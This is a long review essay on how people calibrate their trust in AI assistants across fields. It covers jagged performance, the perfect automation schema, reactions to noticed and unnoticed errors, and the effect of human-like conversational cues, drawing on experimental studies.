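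To test whether this happens with real models, they compared the answers of eight language models with what people would expect after seeing one answer. When unwarranted trust and unwarranted doubt were treated as equally harmful, GPT-4 matched those expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. When mistakes were treated as so harmful that a user would want to be 99% sure before relying on a model, GPT-4 scored lowest, but only slightly, at 0.379 compared with 0.392 for the best model. All eight models are now old, and the expectations were themselves predicted by the small language model. The calculus example shows that a more capable model can mislead its users more, but the experiment is only weak evidence that this is common.

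### Hard for people, hard for the machine?

The programmer may also trust the answer about her contract because the assistant fixes bugs that would take her days. Plenty of people without a law degree can read a standard lease, so she may assume the assistant can too. Dreyfuss and Raux use the term "human projection" for people's assumption that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI.

In one study, ChatGPT 3.5 correctly answered 82% of 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test, and its accuracy was almost unrelated to how hard people found the problems. Yet the 911 participants who predicted its performance expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. They also updated their confidence in ways that would make sense for a human pupil: seeing it solve a hard problem raised their confidence more than seeing it solve an easy one,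 and seeing it fail an easy problem lowered their confidence more than seeing it fail a hard one.

In a model where people also think of ability as a single quantity, Dreyfuss and Raux show that projection leads to all-or-nothing decisions. Someone who sees an AI beat humans at one kind of task concludes that it has more ability than humans, and therefore that it must beat them at the other kind too. To test this, they had participants assign 60 problems, one at a time, to a human or an AI and see whether each was solved. The success rates were:

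| Problems | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 78% | 66% |
| Hard for people | 23% | 66% |

The best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. When the AI had a name and a human-like presentation, 55% of participants ended up choosing that policy, while 34% chose to use the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 73% chose the best policy and 15% chose to use the AI for everything. This sample included only 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, the black-box presentation also made people less likely to use the AI for everything, but it didn't lead more of them to the best policy.

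The mistake also did fairly little harm. Out of ten problems of each kind, participants would solve 14.4 on average with the best policy, 13.2 by using the AI for everything, and only 10.1 by using humans for everything. Those who trusted the AI too broadly therefore still did much better than those who rejected it.

Projection can also make people reject a good assistant. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some useless answers from a parenting-advice chatbot. Some answers were close to the question, such as advice on where to install a car seat in reply to a question about which brand to buy. Others were equally useless but less related to the question, such as one about baby food. Of the parents who saw the less related answers, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Most of the chatbot's answers were very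 useful, so a strange mistake was a poor reason to reject it.

### A bridge with uneven spans

Gans describes jagged performance with a mathematical model. Imagine all possible questions arranged along a line, with similar questions close together. The AI knows the right answer at certain points and has to estimate the answers in between. Gans assumes that the right answer wanders randomly as one moves along the line, so estimates become less reliable further from the known points. For a question at *x* between known points *a* and *b*, the expected squared error is

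(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) ÷ (*b* − *a*)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Its average over a gap is one sixth of the gap's length.

Gans compares this to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person walking across covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the span they are on averages 6.8 metres over the walk (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). In the same way, more questions fall into the large gaps in an AI's knowledge than into the small ones. If the known points are scattered at random, the average question falls into a gap twice as long as the average gap.

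Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the long ones. Gans concludes that larger models make smaller errors but remain just as jagged in relative terms. This follows from the assumption that new knowledge is scattered in the same way as the old. A developer who filled the longest gaps first would make the bridge more even. Even without that, a walker who can tolerate spans of up to 6 metres is safe everywhere on the bridge with twice as many pylons.

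If the known points in the model are equally dense everywhere, the programmer can learn from her year of checking code how dense they are, and therefore how large the assistant's errors about leases are on average. But she can't learn whether her contract falls into a gap. If the density varies between fields, which Gans mentions as a natural extension of the model, she can't even learn the average for leases from the code. If she could see the gaps, she could use the assistant only where it was reliable, and it would be worth having even if its average accuracy was poor.

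### Expected failures and clear failures

If people expect an AI to find the same things hard as they do, a mistake on an easy task should put them off more than a mistake on a hard one. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with 577 US adults and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Participants watched it attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The failures were all on the simplest diagrams for some participants and all on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents per success.

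More failures led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. But the average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment could have missed a true difference of about 3 cents, which is as large as the effect of two extra failures. The comparison also averaged bids over diagrams of different difficulty. A participant who had learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams might have bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, leaving the average unchanged.

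Failures on simple diagrams did lower people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them, compared with failures on complex ones. The researchers also found a sign of the expected effect on bids among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, but this analysis was exploratory. So the experiment doesn't refute Dreyfuss and Raux, who measured beliefs about performance, but it does suggest that people will pay for a tool with odd weaknesses if they can see what the weaknesses are.

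Anthis and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing between alignment and clarity. A tool's pattern of success and failure is aligned if it matches what the user expected beforehand, and clear if the user feels certain about what the tool can and can't do. A tool that fails only on simple diagrams is badly aligned with most people's expectations, but ten examples may be enough to make the pattern clear. Alignment doesn't require a tool to resemble a person. A calculator is aligned because people expect it to be superhuman at arithmetic and unable to hold a conversation.

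Clarity in this sense is a feeling of certainty, so a user can have it and be wrong. The programmer may feel sure that an assistant this good at code can read a lease. Calibrated trust also requires her picture of the assistant to be accurate. She has had a year to correct that picture for code, but she has seen no failures on leases and might not recognise one.

### Trusting a system or its parts

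Automation researchers have asked a similar question, whether people who see one part of a machine fail lose trust in that part or in the whole machine. Lee and See discuss this under the term functional specificity. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into a single estimate for the whole system.

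Keller and Rice published a fuller article on this in 2010. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, point out that it used a small sample from one university and only two gauges, so one unreliable aid was half the system. But later experiments with four and eight gauges found the same effect. Rice and colleagues also asked people to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and trust fell in the aircraft's other equipment as well as in the masks. This may be rational, since an airline that neglects its oxygen masks may neglect other things too.

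People can sometimes judge the parts of a system separately. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes earlier experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which a faulty subsystem did not affect trust in the others. In the paper's own experiment, 82 students used a simulated smart home that controlled the lights in four rooms, and the control for one room became unreliable. Students' trust changed for every room when a single voice assistant ran all four, but fell only for the faulty one when each room had an assistant with its own name and voice. Both groups cut back their use of only the faulty control, however, so students with a single assistant still knew which part to avoid.

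A general-purpose assistant usually has the same name and style whether the subject is code, leases or recipes, which may encourage users to judge it as a whole. But these experiments mostly show distrust spreading after a failure. They provide little evidence about whether trust spreads after a long run of successes, as it would have to in the programmer's case.

### Are newer models more even?

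The programmer's inference would be safer if models had become equally good at everything, but recent work still describes them as uneven. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, published in May 2026, says that progress follows a "jagged frontier" and cites research in which accuracy collapses once problems pass a certain complexity. But a collapse on harder problems of one kind is little evidence of how models differ between code and law. Anthis and colleagues also treat jaggedness as a fact about modern systems, but they deliberately produced the failures in their experiment. Gans's argument that jaggedness persists as models grow is theoretical. None of these works measures whether performance varies less between fields in 2026 models than in 2023 models.

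Models have become much better, but that could make the programmer's inference more tempting without making it safer. Suppose an old model gets 90% of coding questions and 60% of tenancy questions right, and a new one gets 99% and 80%. The gap between the fields has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 19, but the new model is wrong 20 times as often about tenancies as about code, up from four times for the old one. The programmer would have found a mistake in every tenth piece of the old model's code, which might have made her wary of its legal advice. She may be less wary of the new model because she finds a mistake in only every hundredth piece of code, even though a fifth of its answers about tenancies are still wrong.

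## The expectation that machines are perfect

When the programmer finds a mistake in the assistant's code, she might fix it and carry on, or she might decide that the assistant is broken and stop trusting it. Automation researchers have often expected the second reaction. They attribute it to the perfect automation schema, the belief that machines work nearly without error and that a machine that makes a mistake is broken. People know that humans make mistakes, so they should forgive a human adviser more easily.

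The schema leads to two predictions about a machine and a human adviser who perform equally well. Let *M*₀ and *H*₀ be people's trust in the machine and the human before either has made a mistake, and *M*₁ and *H*₁ their trust after both have made the same mistake.

- High start: *M*₀ > *H*₀
- Steep fall: *M*₀ − *M*₁ > *H*₀ − *H*₁

In a stronger version of the steep fall, trust in the machine ends up below trust in the human (*M*₁ < *H*₁). Both predictions compare a machine with a person, so the result may depend on who that person is. Neither implies that trust in the machine is too high or too low for what it can do.

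### Looking for a camouflaged soldier

Dzindolet and colleagues proposed the schema in 2002 to explain a puzzling result. Students judged whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated detector or another person. They said they expected more of the detector, but they were more likely to neglect its help than the person's. If they had expected the detector to be nearly perfect, its mistakes could have disappointed them more.

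In one of the group's experiments, students predicted before they started that the detector would make about 14 errors on 200 slides (93% accuracy) and a human about 46 (77%). The researchers had told them that the detector wasn't perfect, which may be why they didn't predict zero errors. The human was the previous participant, so the students were comparing the detector with somebody like themselves.

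Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three more studies with slides of this kind. Students considered the detectors trustworthy at first, but after seeing them make errors they distrusted even the reliable ones. Explaining why a detector might err prevented this loss of trust, but it also made students trust and use the detector more when that wasn't warranted, so it didn't help them judge when to trust it.

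People can also ignore an aid for reasons other than distrust. In one of the group's earlier experiments, some students felt they should earn their reward through their own work. About 44% of those with a human aid and 17% of those with the detector gave this kind of reason. A failure also doesn't always change what people do. In experiments by Lee and Moray in the early 1990s, people running a simulated orange juice plant rarely switched a subsystem between automatic and manual control, even after it had failed.

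In 2007, Madhavan and Wiegmann reviewed research on trust in people and in automation. They argued that people begin with higher expectations of a machine than of a person, so the machine's errors stand out more and reduce trust in it more.

### High expectations and all-or-none thinking

People presumably differ in how strongly they hold the schema. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Huber, Lee and colleagues, 2015) introduced a questionnaire to measure this. Researchers usually cite it under the name of co-author Stephanie Merritt. People rate its ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from each of its two scales. The high-expectations scale includes "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions." The all-or-none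 thinking scale includes "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken."

In two studies, participants completed the questionnaire, worked with imperfect automated aids and reported their trust. Those who scored higher on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after errors, but high expectations did not predict the loss. The two scales were only weakly correlated, and Huber and colleagues concluded that all-or-none thinking alone may be the better measure of the schema.

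Two people with equally high expectations of an assistant can react very differently to a mistake. In a made-up example, Ann and Ben both expect an assistant to be right 95% of the time. Ann is 90% sure it is perfect, and thinks it is otherwise broken and right only half the time (0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%). Ben assumes every assistant makes some mistakes, and is as sure of his estimate as if he had already seen 95 right answers out of 100. After one wrong answer, Ann knows the assistant isn't perfect, so her estimate drops to 50%. Ben has in effect seen 95 right answers out of 101, so his estimate drops to 94%.

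Gibson, Capiola and colleagues report that the questionnaire's scales had poor internal consistency, meaning that people's answers to statements on the same scale didn't agree well with each other. They wrote a more consistent version, but it was no better at predicting whether people found a system trustworthy, intended to rely on it or would endorse its use. They also note a suggestion from the 2015 paper that high expectations are closer to a general readiness to trust machines than to the schema itself.

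If that is right, high initial trust and a steep fall in trust may be typical of different people. *Trust in the Danger Zone*, a study of robots that assess threats, found that people who scored higher on all-or-none thinking trusted the robots less. It also raises the possibility that people will forgive robots more as robots come to seem more human-like.

### A fellow student or an expert

The result is different when the comparison is with an experienced human. Researchers in Berlin ran three online experiments in 2020 and 2021, with 823 participants in the final samples. Each participant made ten decisions about loan applications, simulated X-rays or containers at a chemical plant. They received advice that supposedly came from an AI based on neural networks, an older decision-support program with fixed rules, or an experienced colleague. The researchers described all three as more than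 90% reliable.

For half the participants, the seventh piece of advice was obviously wrong. In the loan task, for example, the adviser recommended a full loan for somebody with no job and large debts. After the ten decisions, participants rated their trust from 0 to 100.

| Task | Experienced colleague | AI | Older program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 85 | 76 | 78 |
| X-rays | 83 | 66 | 70 |
| Chemical plant | 79 | 67 | 67 |

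Participants trusted the colleague most in every task, and an error did not reduce trust in the machines more than trust in the colleague. The drop in trust was also fairly small. In the loan task, average trust was 81 among people who had seen no error and 78 among those who had seen one, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers suggested the name "imperfect automation schema" for people's tendency to trust automated support less than a human expert from the start.

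"From the start" goes slightly beyond what these experiments measured, since participants rated their trust only after all ten decisions. They may also not have believed that a colleague was advising them. Rieger and colleagues (2024) followed trust over time in another simulated X-ray task, in which the adviser was perfect at first, then made mistakes, then was perfect again. The researchers described the adviser as an AI, a human expert or a human novice. People trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice, and were equally forgiving of all three.

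The high start therefore depends largely on which human the machine is compared with. If people trust a machine more than a fellow student but less than an expert, *M*₀ > *H*₀ is true for the student and false for the expert, although *M*₀ is the same. This can also explain why GPT-5, even before it had a track record, was so much more persuasive than the human advisers in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, who were lay people.

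The steep fall is harder to reconcile with Rieger and colleagues' finding that forgiveness did not differ even between the AI and the novice. One obvious mistake in ten decisions may reduce trust less than repeated mistakes over a long series of slides. In the two decades between the experiments, people may also have become more used to software that makes mistakes.

A patient who trusts an assistant less than a doctor may still trust it far more than it deserves. When the clinic is closed, the alternative may be the patient's own guess or a friend's opinion, so comparing trust in the assistant with trust in a novice may be a better guide to what the patient will do.

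The Berlin experiments also suggest that the perfect automation schema can't fully explain why people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* offers the schema as a possible explanation, because errors disappoint people who expected none. But in the loan task, people who had received ten correct recommendations out of ten still put their adviser's reliability at only 86% on average, and they underestimated the colleague as much as the machines.

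The preference for humans reversed for loans when the researchers asked people whether they would want such an adviser to be the sole judge of their own case. Willingness averaged 3.7 out of 7 for the AI, 3.9 for the older program and 2.8 for the human, all below the middle of the scale. The researchers think people may expect machines to be more consistent and less biased. For X-rays, however, people were no more willing to be judged by the AI than by the human. Somebody who describes their own rash to an assistant is both taking advice and having their case judged, so it isn't obvious which preference will matter more.

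### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two other well-known findings are easy to confuse with the schema. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion. Their participants chose whether to stake a bonus on forecasts from a statistical model or from a human, who was either the participant or someone else. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it do better than the human. The main comparison is between these two groups, and the outcome is which forecaster they chose.

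Logg, Minson and Moore described algorithm appreciation in 2019. They gave people the same numerical advice under different labels, and people shifted their estimates further towards it when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and experienced forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did.

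These findings are compatible, because people may favour an algorithm until they see its mistakes. Their trust would then start high and fall, but neither finding requires anybody to expect perfection. Dietvorst's participants might have thought, for example, that a human forecaster would learn from mistakes and the model wouldn't. A lay user who asks an assistant about a lease is usually more like Logg's participants, who had advice but no result to compare it with.

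### Do users of assistants expect perfection?

There seems to be no published study in which users of language models took the Merritt questionnaire. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* uses ChatGPT to illustrate the schema, because many users trusted its output before they learned it could invent citations. But the paper doesn't measure what those users expected, and it offers another explanation for their trust, that they stood to gain a lot from using ChatGPT.

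The closest evidence concerns general readiness to trust machines. He, Wang and He (2024), in *The Influence of Task and Group Disparities*, surveyed 222 people in mainland China who had used language models for psychotherapy. Readiness to trust machines was by far the strongest predictor of trust in language models, although the link was weaker among people with more severe depression. If high expectations are similar to this readiness, they probably carry over to assistants. But the link is unsurprising, since language models are a kind of machine, and the survey did not examine what happens after an error.

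People can also rely heavily on an assistant without expecting it to be perfect. *Beyond Tools* (2025), a study of heavy users, describes a woman who left whole decisions about courses and housing to ChatGPT. She considered it rational and more consistent than people, whose advice might depend on when she asked. Another participant thought of language models as average decision-makers, but relied on them for social decisions because he considered his own social understanding below average. Dzindolet's group had similarly argued that people use an automated aid when they think it is more reliable than they are. Lay users who would otherwise have to guess can easily conclude that an assistant is more reliable than they are.

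*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) comes closer to describing a belief in perfect machines. It examines how people turn to language models as "all-knowing authorities" on subjective personal questions. In 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people, such requests became more common over time. The participants underestimated how often they made these requests and were unhappy with the habit when they saw the analysis. Still, somebody can ask an assistant whether to leave their partner without believing it is infallible. Questions like this also seldom have an answer that later turns out to be clearly false, so even a user who expects perfection may never be disappointed.

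### Errors the user never notices

The steep fall can only happen if the user notices an error. Suppose an assistant gets a share *e* of its answers wrong and the user notices a share *d* of those mistakes. On average, the user will notice one mistake in every

1 ÷ (*e* × *d*)

answers. The programmer's assistant gets 1% of its code wrong, and she notices practically all of these mistakes when she runs it, so she sees one in about 100 pieces of code. It gets 20% of tenancy questions wrong, but say that she notices only one in 50 of those mistakes. She will then see one in about 250 answers (1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.02)). From what she notices, the assistant will look more than twice as reliable on tenancy law as on code, although it is in fact much less reliable there. And hardly anybody asks 250 questions about a lease.

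All-or-none thinking makes this worse. Ann was 90% sure that her assistant was perfect, and thought that a broken one would be right half the time. If she counts an answer as right whenever she notices nothing wrong, five such answers will make her more than 99% sure that the assistant is perfect. But if she couldn't have recognised a mistake, those answers are no evidence. A lay user can therefore start with high trust and never correct it in the way the schema predicts.

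Laboratory experiments can easily miss this problem because measuring forgiveness requires errors that people notice. The Berlin researchers made the seventh recommendation obviously wrong and excluded everyone who followed it exactly, which removed 77 of the 450 people who had received it. This was reasonable, since the researchers couldn't tell whether these people had trusted the adviser too much or hadn't been paying attention. But a lay user who accepts a wrong answer about a lease is much more like the excluded people than the rest.

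### After a noticed mistake

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT's hallucinations, which are false but plausible statements. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% had noticed a hallucination, 18% had not and 14% weren't sure. Asked how such experiences had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss.

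A steep fall in trust was therefore a fairly common reaction, but most people didn't report one. The 49% are hard to interpret because they may include people who never noticed a hallucination and people who had little trust to lose. One participant had been "very skeptical from the beginning". Only six people expressed unrestricted trust, which doesn't suggest that many expected perfection when surveyed. Some may have expected it earlier. One recalled believing "almost naively" that ChatGPT would probably answer every question correctly.

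Some participants lost trust during the survey, when the researchers showed them an example of a hallucination. One wrote that now "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". This is close to what the schema predicts, though the researchers had to point out the problem. Another, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wondered whether to stop using it. Neither had learned which of the answers they had already received were wrong.

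Ryser and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that people calibrate their trust to the situation, but they didn't compare anyone's trust with ChatGPT's accuracy. One participant trusted its information "100%" when a mistake didn't matter and 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. Higher stakes are a good reason to demand more evidence before acting, but they don't make an answer more likely to be wrong. Another participant's rule is more useful for a lay user: they never trusted ChatGPT with important, complex questions in fields they knew nothing about. The researchers acknowledge that users who know little about a subject may not detect hallucinations, and that their misplaced trust can then persist.

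People also seem to react differently to different kinds of mistake. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people imaginary conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and apologised to a user called Alice. It gave the wrong time for a reservation, invented a research article, or suggested careers in nursing and teaching when she wanted to be an engineer. The researchers deliberately chose mistakes that a user could detect. Alice probably remembered her booking, she looked up the article, and she knew her own interests.

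On average, participants disagreed slightly that they would be angry or stop using the chatbot, scoring between 3.3 and 3.7 out of 7 for the three mistakes. They were more willing to trust its next answer after the wrong reservation time than after the invented article or the biased suggestion. In their comments, 18% expressed distrust after the invented article and 9% after the wrong time. Someone who thinks any error means a machine is broken would have no reason to treat these mistakes differently. But participants only imagined the mistakes, and someone who missed a real dinner because of a wrong time might be less forgiving.

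Participants generally preferred apologies that explained the mistake, but had no clear preference when the chatbot had invented an article. A preference for an apology doesn't show that it restored trust, and Dzindolet's experiments are a reason to be careful with explanations that do restore it. In the explanatory apology for the invented article, the chatbot said it generated responses from patterns in its training data without checking them, and then recommended another article. Alice could have looked that one up too, but in the script she replies that it "sounds right" and thanks the chatbot.

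## Human-like conversation, and whether it has replaced the expectation of perfection

The researchers scripted Alice's thanks, but plenty of real users also thank assistants they know are programs. This politeness is harmless, but people may also bring riskier habits from human conversation, such as believing somebody because they are friendly and seem to have listened. Gulati and Oliver think chatbot users mistake fluency and politeness for competence. A stronger claim is that human-like conversation has replaced the expectation of perfection as a reason for trust, which would explain why people trust assistants they know to be fallible.

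### The cue and the impression it makes

A human-like cue is a feature of a conversation that makes an assistant seem like a person, such as a name, a voice, small talk or the word "I". The developer chooses these cues, but the same greeting can give two users very different impressions of how human the assistant is.

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people, mostly in the US, ask a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser's eight versions varied in picture (a human photo or a computer), name ("David" or something like "bot#156") and writing style (friendly or distant and procedural). Participants then rated on seven-point scales how human-like the adviser seemed and how much they trusted it.

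The friendly style raised the adviser's average rating for human-likeness from 3.71 to 4.00, and the photo raised it from 3.75 to 3.95. The name made no difference. Differences between the eight versions accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in ratings, and the rest was between people who had seen the same version.

Trust did not differ significantly between the versions, but participants who found the adviser more human-like also trusted it more. The correlation was 0.39 for cognitive trust (in the adviser's competence) and 0.59 for affective trust (in its warmth and goodwill). Reani and colleagues conclude that the cues increase trust indirectly, by making the adviser seem more human-like. This is possible, but researchers cannot assign impressions at random, and the same correlation would appear if some participants rated the adviser highly on both measures because they liked its recommendation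 or because they give everything high marks.

Even if the correlation were entirely causal, the cues would have had little effect on trust. Participants who rated the adviser one point higher for human-likeness gave it about 0.21 points more cognitive trust. The friendly style added 0.29 points of human-likeness, so it would have added about 0.06 points of cognitive trust (0.29 × 0.21) and, by the same calculation, 0.12 points of affective trust. The experiment would have missed effects of this size more often than not. It therefore suggests that a photo and some small talk affect trust only slightly in a short, guided exchange, but it doesn't show that such cues have no effect.

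A voice may be a stronger human-like cue than the word "I". In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 people in the US asked a simulated language model questions. When the model spoke its answers as well as displaying them, people found it more human-like and rated its information as more accurate. Having the model call itself "I" instead of "the system" raised accuracy ratings in only one of the five subject areas.

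### Social rules and snap judgments about machines

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, gave one of the two main accounts of why human-like cues might affect trust. They argued that people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it. In one of the experiments they reviewed, people who had worked with a computer rated its performance higher if they answered on that computer than if they answered on another computer or on paper, much as they might be kinder about a colleague's work to the colleague's face. In another, people thought a computer with a female voice taught them more about love and relationships than one with a male voice, although the content was the same.

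The participants in such experiments were used to computers and denied that they would treat one as a person, so Nass and Moon rejected the explanation that people believe computers are human. They thought that a few cues, such as language and turn-taking, are enough to trigger a familiar social habit, and that people then overlook the reasons it doesn't apply. A user can therefore know that an assistant is a program and still be influenced by its conversational manner.

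The second account, S. Shyam Sundar's machine heuristic, concerns beliefs about machines in general. The heuristic is a snap judgment that something is true of an adviser because it is a machine. It can be positive, that machines are accurate and objective, or negative, that they are rigid, unfeeling and incapable of subjective judgment. The positive version resembles the high expectations in the perfect automation schema, but it doesn't include the idea that a machine that makes a mistake must be broken.

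In this account, cues in the interface trigger or suppress these judgments, so a human-like cue can raise or lower trust. If it makes people forget that they are dealing with a machine, they may stop thinking of the assistant as rigid, but also stop thinking of it as objective. Somebody asking whether to leave their partner would probably trust the assistant more as a result, since they want an adviser who understands feelings, while somebody who wants a column of figures added up might trust it less.

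### Does trust last longer in a human-like adviser?

*Almost Human* (de Visser et al., 2016) reports three experiments in which participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like advisers declined less, particularly when participants were more uncertain. When the advisers also made human-like attempts to repair trust, the differences between them largely disappeared.

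De Visser and colleagues call this trust resilience. It may be good when an adviser makes one unlucky mistake, but it can leave users overconfident when an assistant becomes less accurate. Suppose an assistant's accuracy falls from 95% to 60%. A user whose trust falls from 95% to 65% is still almost calibrated, while one whose trust falls only to 85% is badly overconfident. The second user's trust has low temporal specificity, because it has hardly responded to the change in the assistant.

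*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari and colleagues, 2024) tested the same idea with a vocabulary task and found little sign of resilience. Sixty participants guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, they guessed alone, saw a recommendation, rated their trust and made a final choice. The four advisers were a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, and the reliability of each fell from 100% to 67.5%, then 50%, then 0%. The decline in trust varied by adviser, but the human-like ones had no clear advantage.

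Sixty people is a small sample for comparing four patterns of decline, so Hapsari and colleagues could have missed a modest effect. But each participant met all four advisers, which makes the comparisons more precise, though it may also have made it easier for participants to compare the advisers' failures. Together, the two studies suggest that human-like cues can slow the loss of trust in some circumstances, but they don't establish that this happens with assistants, because neither used a modern one that can argue for its wrong answer.

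### False health advice from a chatty assistant

The most direct evidence about assistants comes from Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* (2026). They told 477 US adults that they were testing a new AI health assistant, and had it give them false information. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, according to a university press release by McVerry (2026), *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

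The Russian newspaper Век describes the set-up in more detail in *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026). The assistant was called Aida, and all participants saw essentially the same prepared dialogue. Only the more conversational version of Aida greeted participants, made small talk, referred back to earlier details and displayed its replies letter by letter as if typing.

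Participants trusted the conversational version more. Liao and Sundar explain this by the negative machine heuristic: the cues made people less likely to think of Aida as mechanical and incapable of judgment, and the less people thought of it that way, the more they trusted it.

It is less clear whether the cues also made people think Aida was more accurate. According to Век, they did not make Aida seem more accurate or objective, but McVerry writes that people who saw the conversational version were more likely to find its information credible. These findings can both be true, because the first is about the source and the second is about what it said. For example, a patient may believe a friendly neighbour's claim about ginger without thinking the neighbour knows much about cancer.

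The effect on trust is better established than its explanation by the negative machine heuristic. In an earlier conference abstract about an experiment with the same design and number of participants, Liao and Sundar attributed the result to the social presence heuristic, the sense of being with somebody. The two explanations may be nearly the same, since an assistant that feels like company is unlikely to seem mechanical. The researchers randomly assigned the cues but not people's impressions of Aida, so some people may have found Aida less mechanical because they had already decided to trust it.

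The experiment also varied whether people could check the information. Those who checked it found it less credible, while a visible reminder that they could check made little difference. When checking was optional, 61 of 122 people did so.

All of Aida's key claims were false, so the experiment can't show whether the cues made people worse at telling false claims from true ones or just more trusting of all claims. A cue that raised belief in true and false claims equally would not change resolution.

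### A scientist in a chat window

In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested a chat-style presentation of correct information. They asked 1,059 adults in Germany to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Participants then read answers from either a chatbot called ChatAI or a human scientist. Half saw the answers appear gradually in a chat with typing indicators, and the others saw all the text at once under headings.

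Participants rated the scientist as more trustworthy (5.64 against 5.11 out of 7) and more objective than the chatbot, and the scientist's information as more credible (5.38 against 4.96). The researchers had predicted the opposite on all three measures because they expected the positive machine heuristic to favour the chatbot.

The chat made both the scientist and the chatbot seem more objective, although the researchers had predicted it would make them seem less so. This effect was about as large as the effect of attributing the answers to a scientist rather than a chatbot. The chat also raised ratings of both sources' trustworthiness and credibility.

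The human scientist also benefited from the chat format, which is hard to explain if chatting works by making people forget their dislike of machines. A chat can't make a human seem less like a machine, at least not in the ordinary sense. Greussing and colleagues suggest that people may associate quick replies with honesty, because there is less time to make something up. The gradual presentation may also have made people read the text more attentively. The static version also had headings, so it may have seemed more like a leaflet than an answer to a person's question.

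The experiment is less informative about how people come to think a source is trustworthy. Ratings of objectivity strongly predicted ratings of trustworthiness (a standardised coefficient of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match if there were no other predictors). But the two questionnaires may have measured the same general impression, in which case it explains little to say that people trust a source because they see it as objective.

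### An AI nurse is no better than ChatGPT

A job title can be a human-like cue too. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 US adults three conversations in which somebody asked for health advice. They told participants that the advice came from a licensed nurse, from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or from ChatGPT.

Participants rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice 3.53 out of 5, the AI nurse's 3.13 and ChatGPT's 3.21, averaged over a question about eating eggs and one about chest discomfort. The difference between the two AI sources could easily be due to chance. Participants also rated the human nurse as more competent and benevolent, although both AI sources scored above the middle of the scale.

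Nass and Moon would probably have expected the title "AI nurse" to increase trust. In one experiment they described, people thought the same news items were better when they saw them on a television labelled as a news specialist than on an ordinary one. The title is a more sensible reason to trust a source than a label on a television, but it made no measurable difference. Perhaps people already assumed that ChatGPT knew about health. Landrum and colleagues also point out that ChatGPT was familiar, while the AI nurse was new to everybody.

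The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Some participants saw advice that fitted common expectations, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Others saw accurate advice that didn't, such as treating acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. On average, participants rated the credibility of the expected advice at 3.46 and the surprising advice at 3.12. The gap was 0.48 points in the chest-discomfort case and 0.20 in the case about eggs.

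People therefore judged the advice partly by whether it agreed with what they already thought. Like counting agreements without feedback, this helps only if the user's own ideas are usually right. A lay user who distrusts surprising advice will reject some of an assistant's most useful answers, most readily when a lot is at stake.

### Intelligence and feelings

An assistant may seem human-like because it appears to reason well or because it appears to have feelings. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) separated these two qualities in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. They asked 410 people how capable they thought a language model was of various mental states, including consciousness. Participants then made decisions that they could revise after advice from a language model.

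People who thought the model was more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who thought it was more capable of feelings took it slightly less often. There was strong evidence against the idea that people who attributed consciousness to the model would follow its advice more often.

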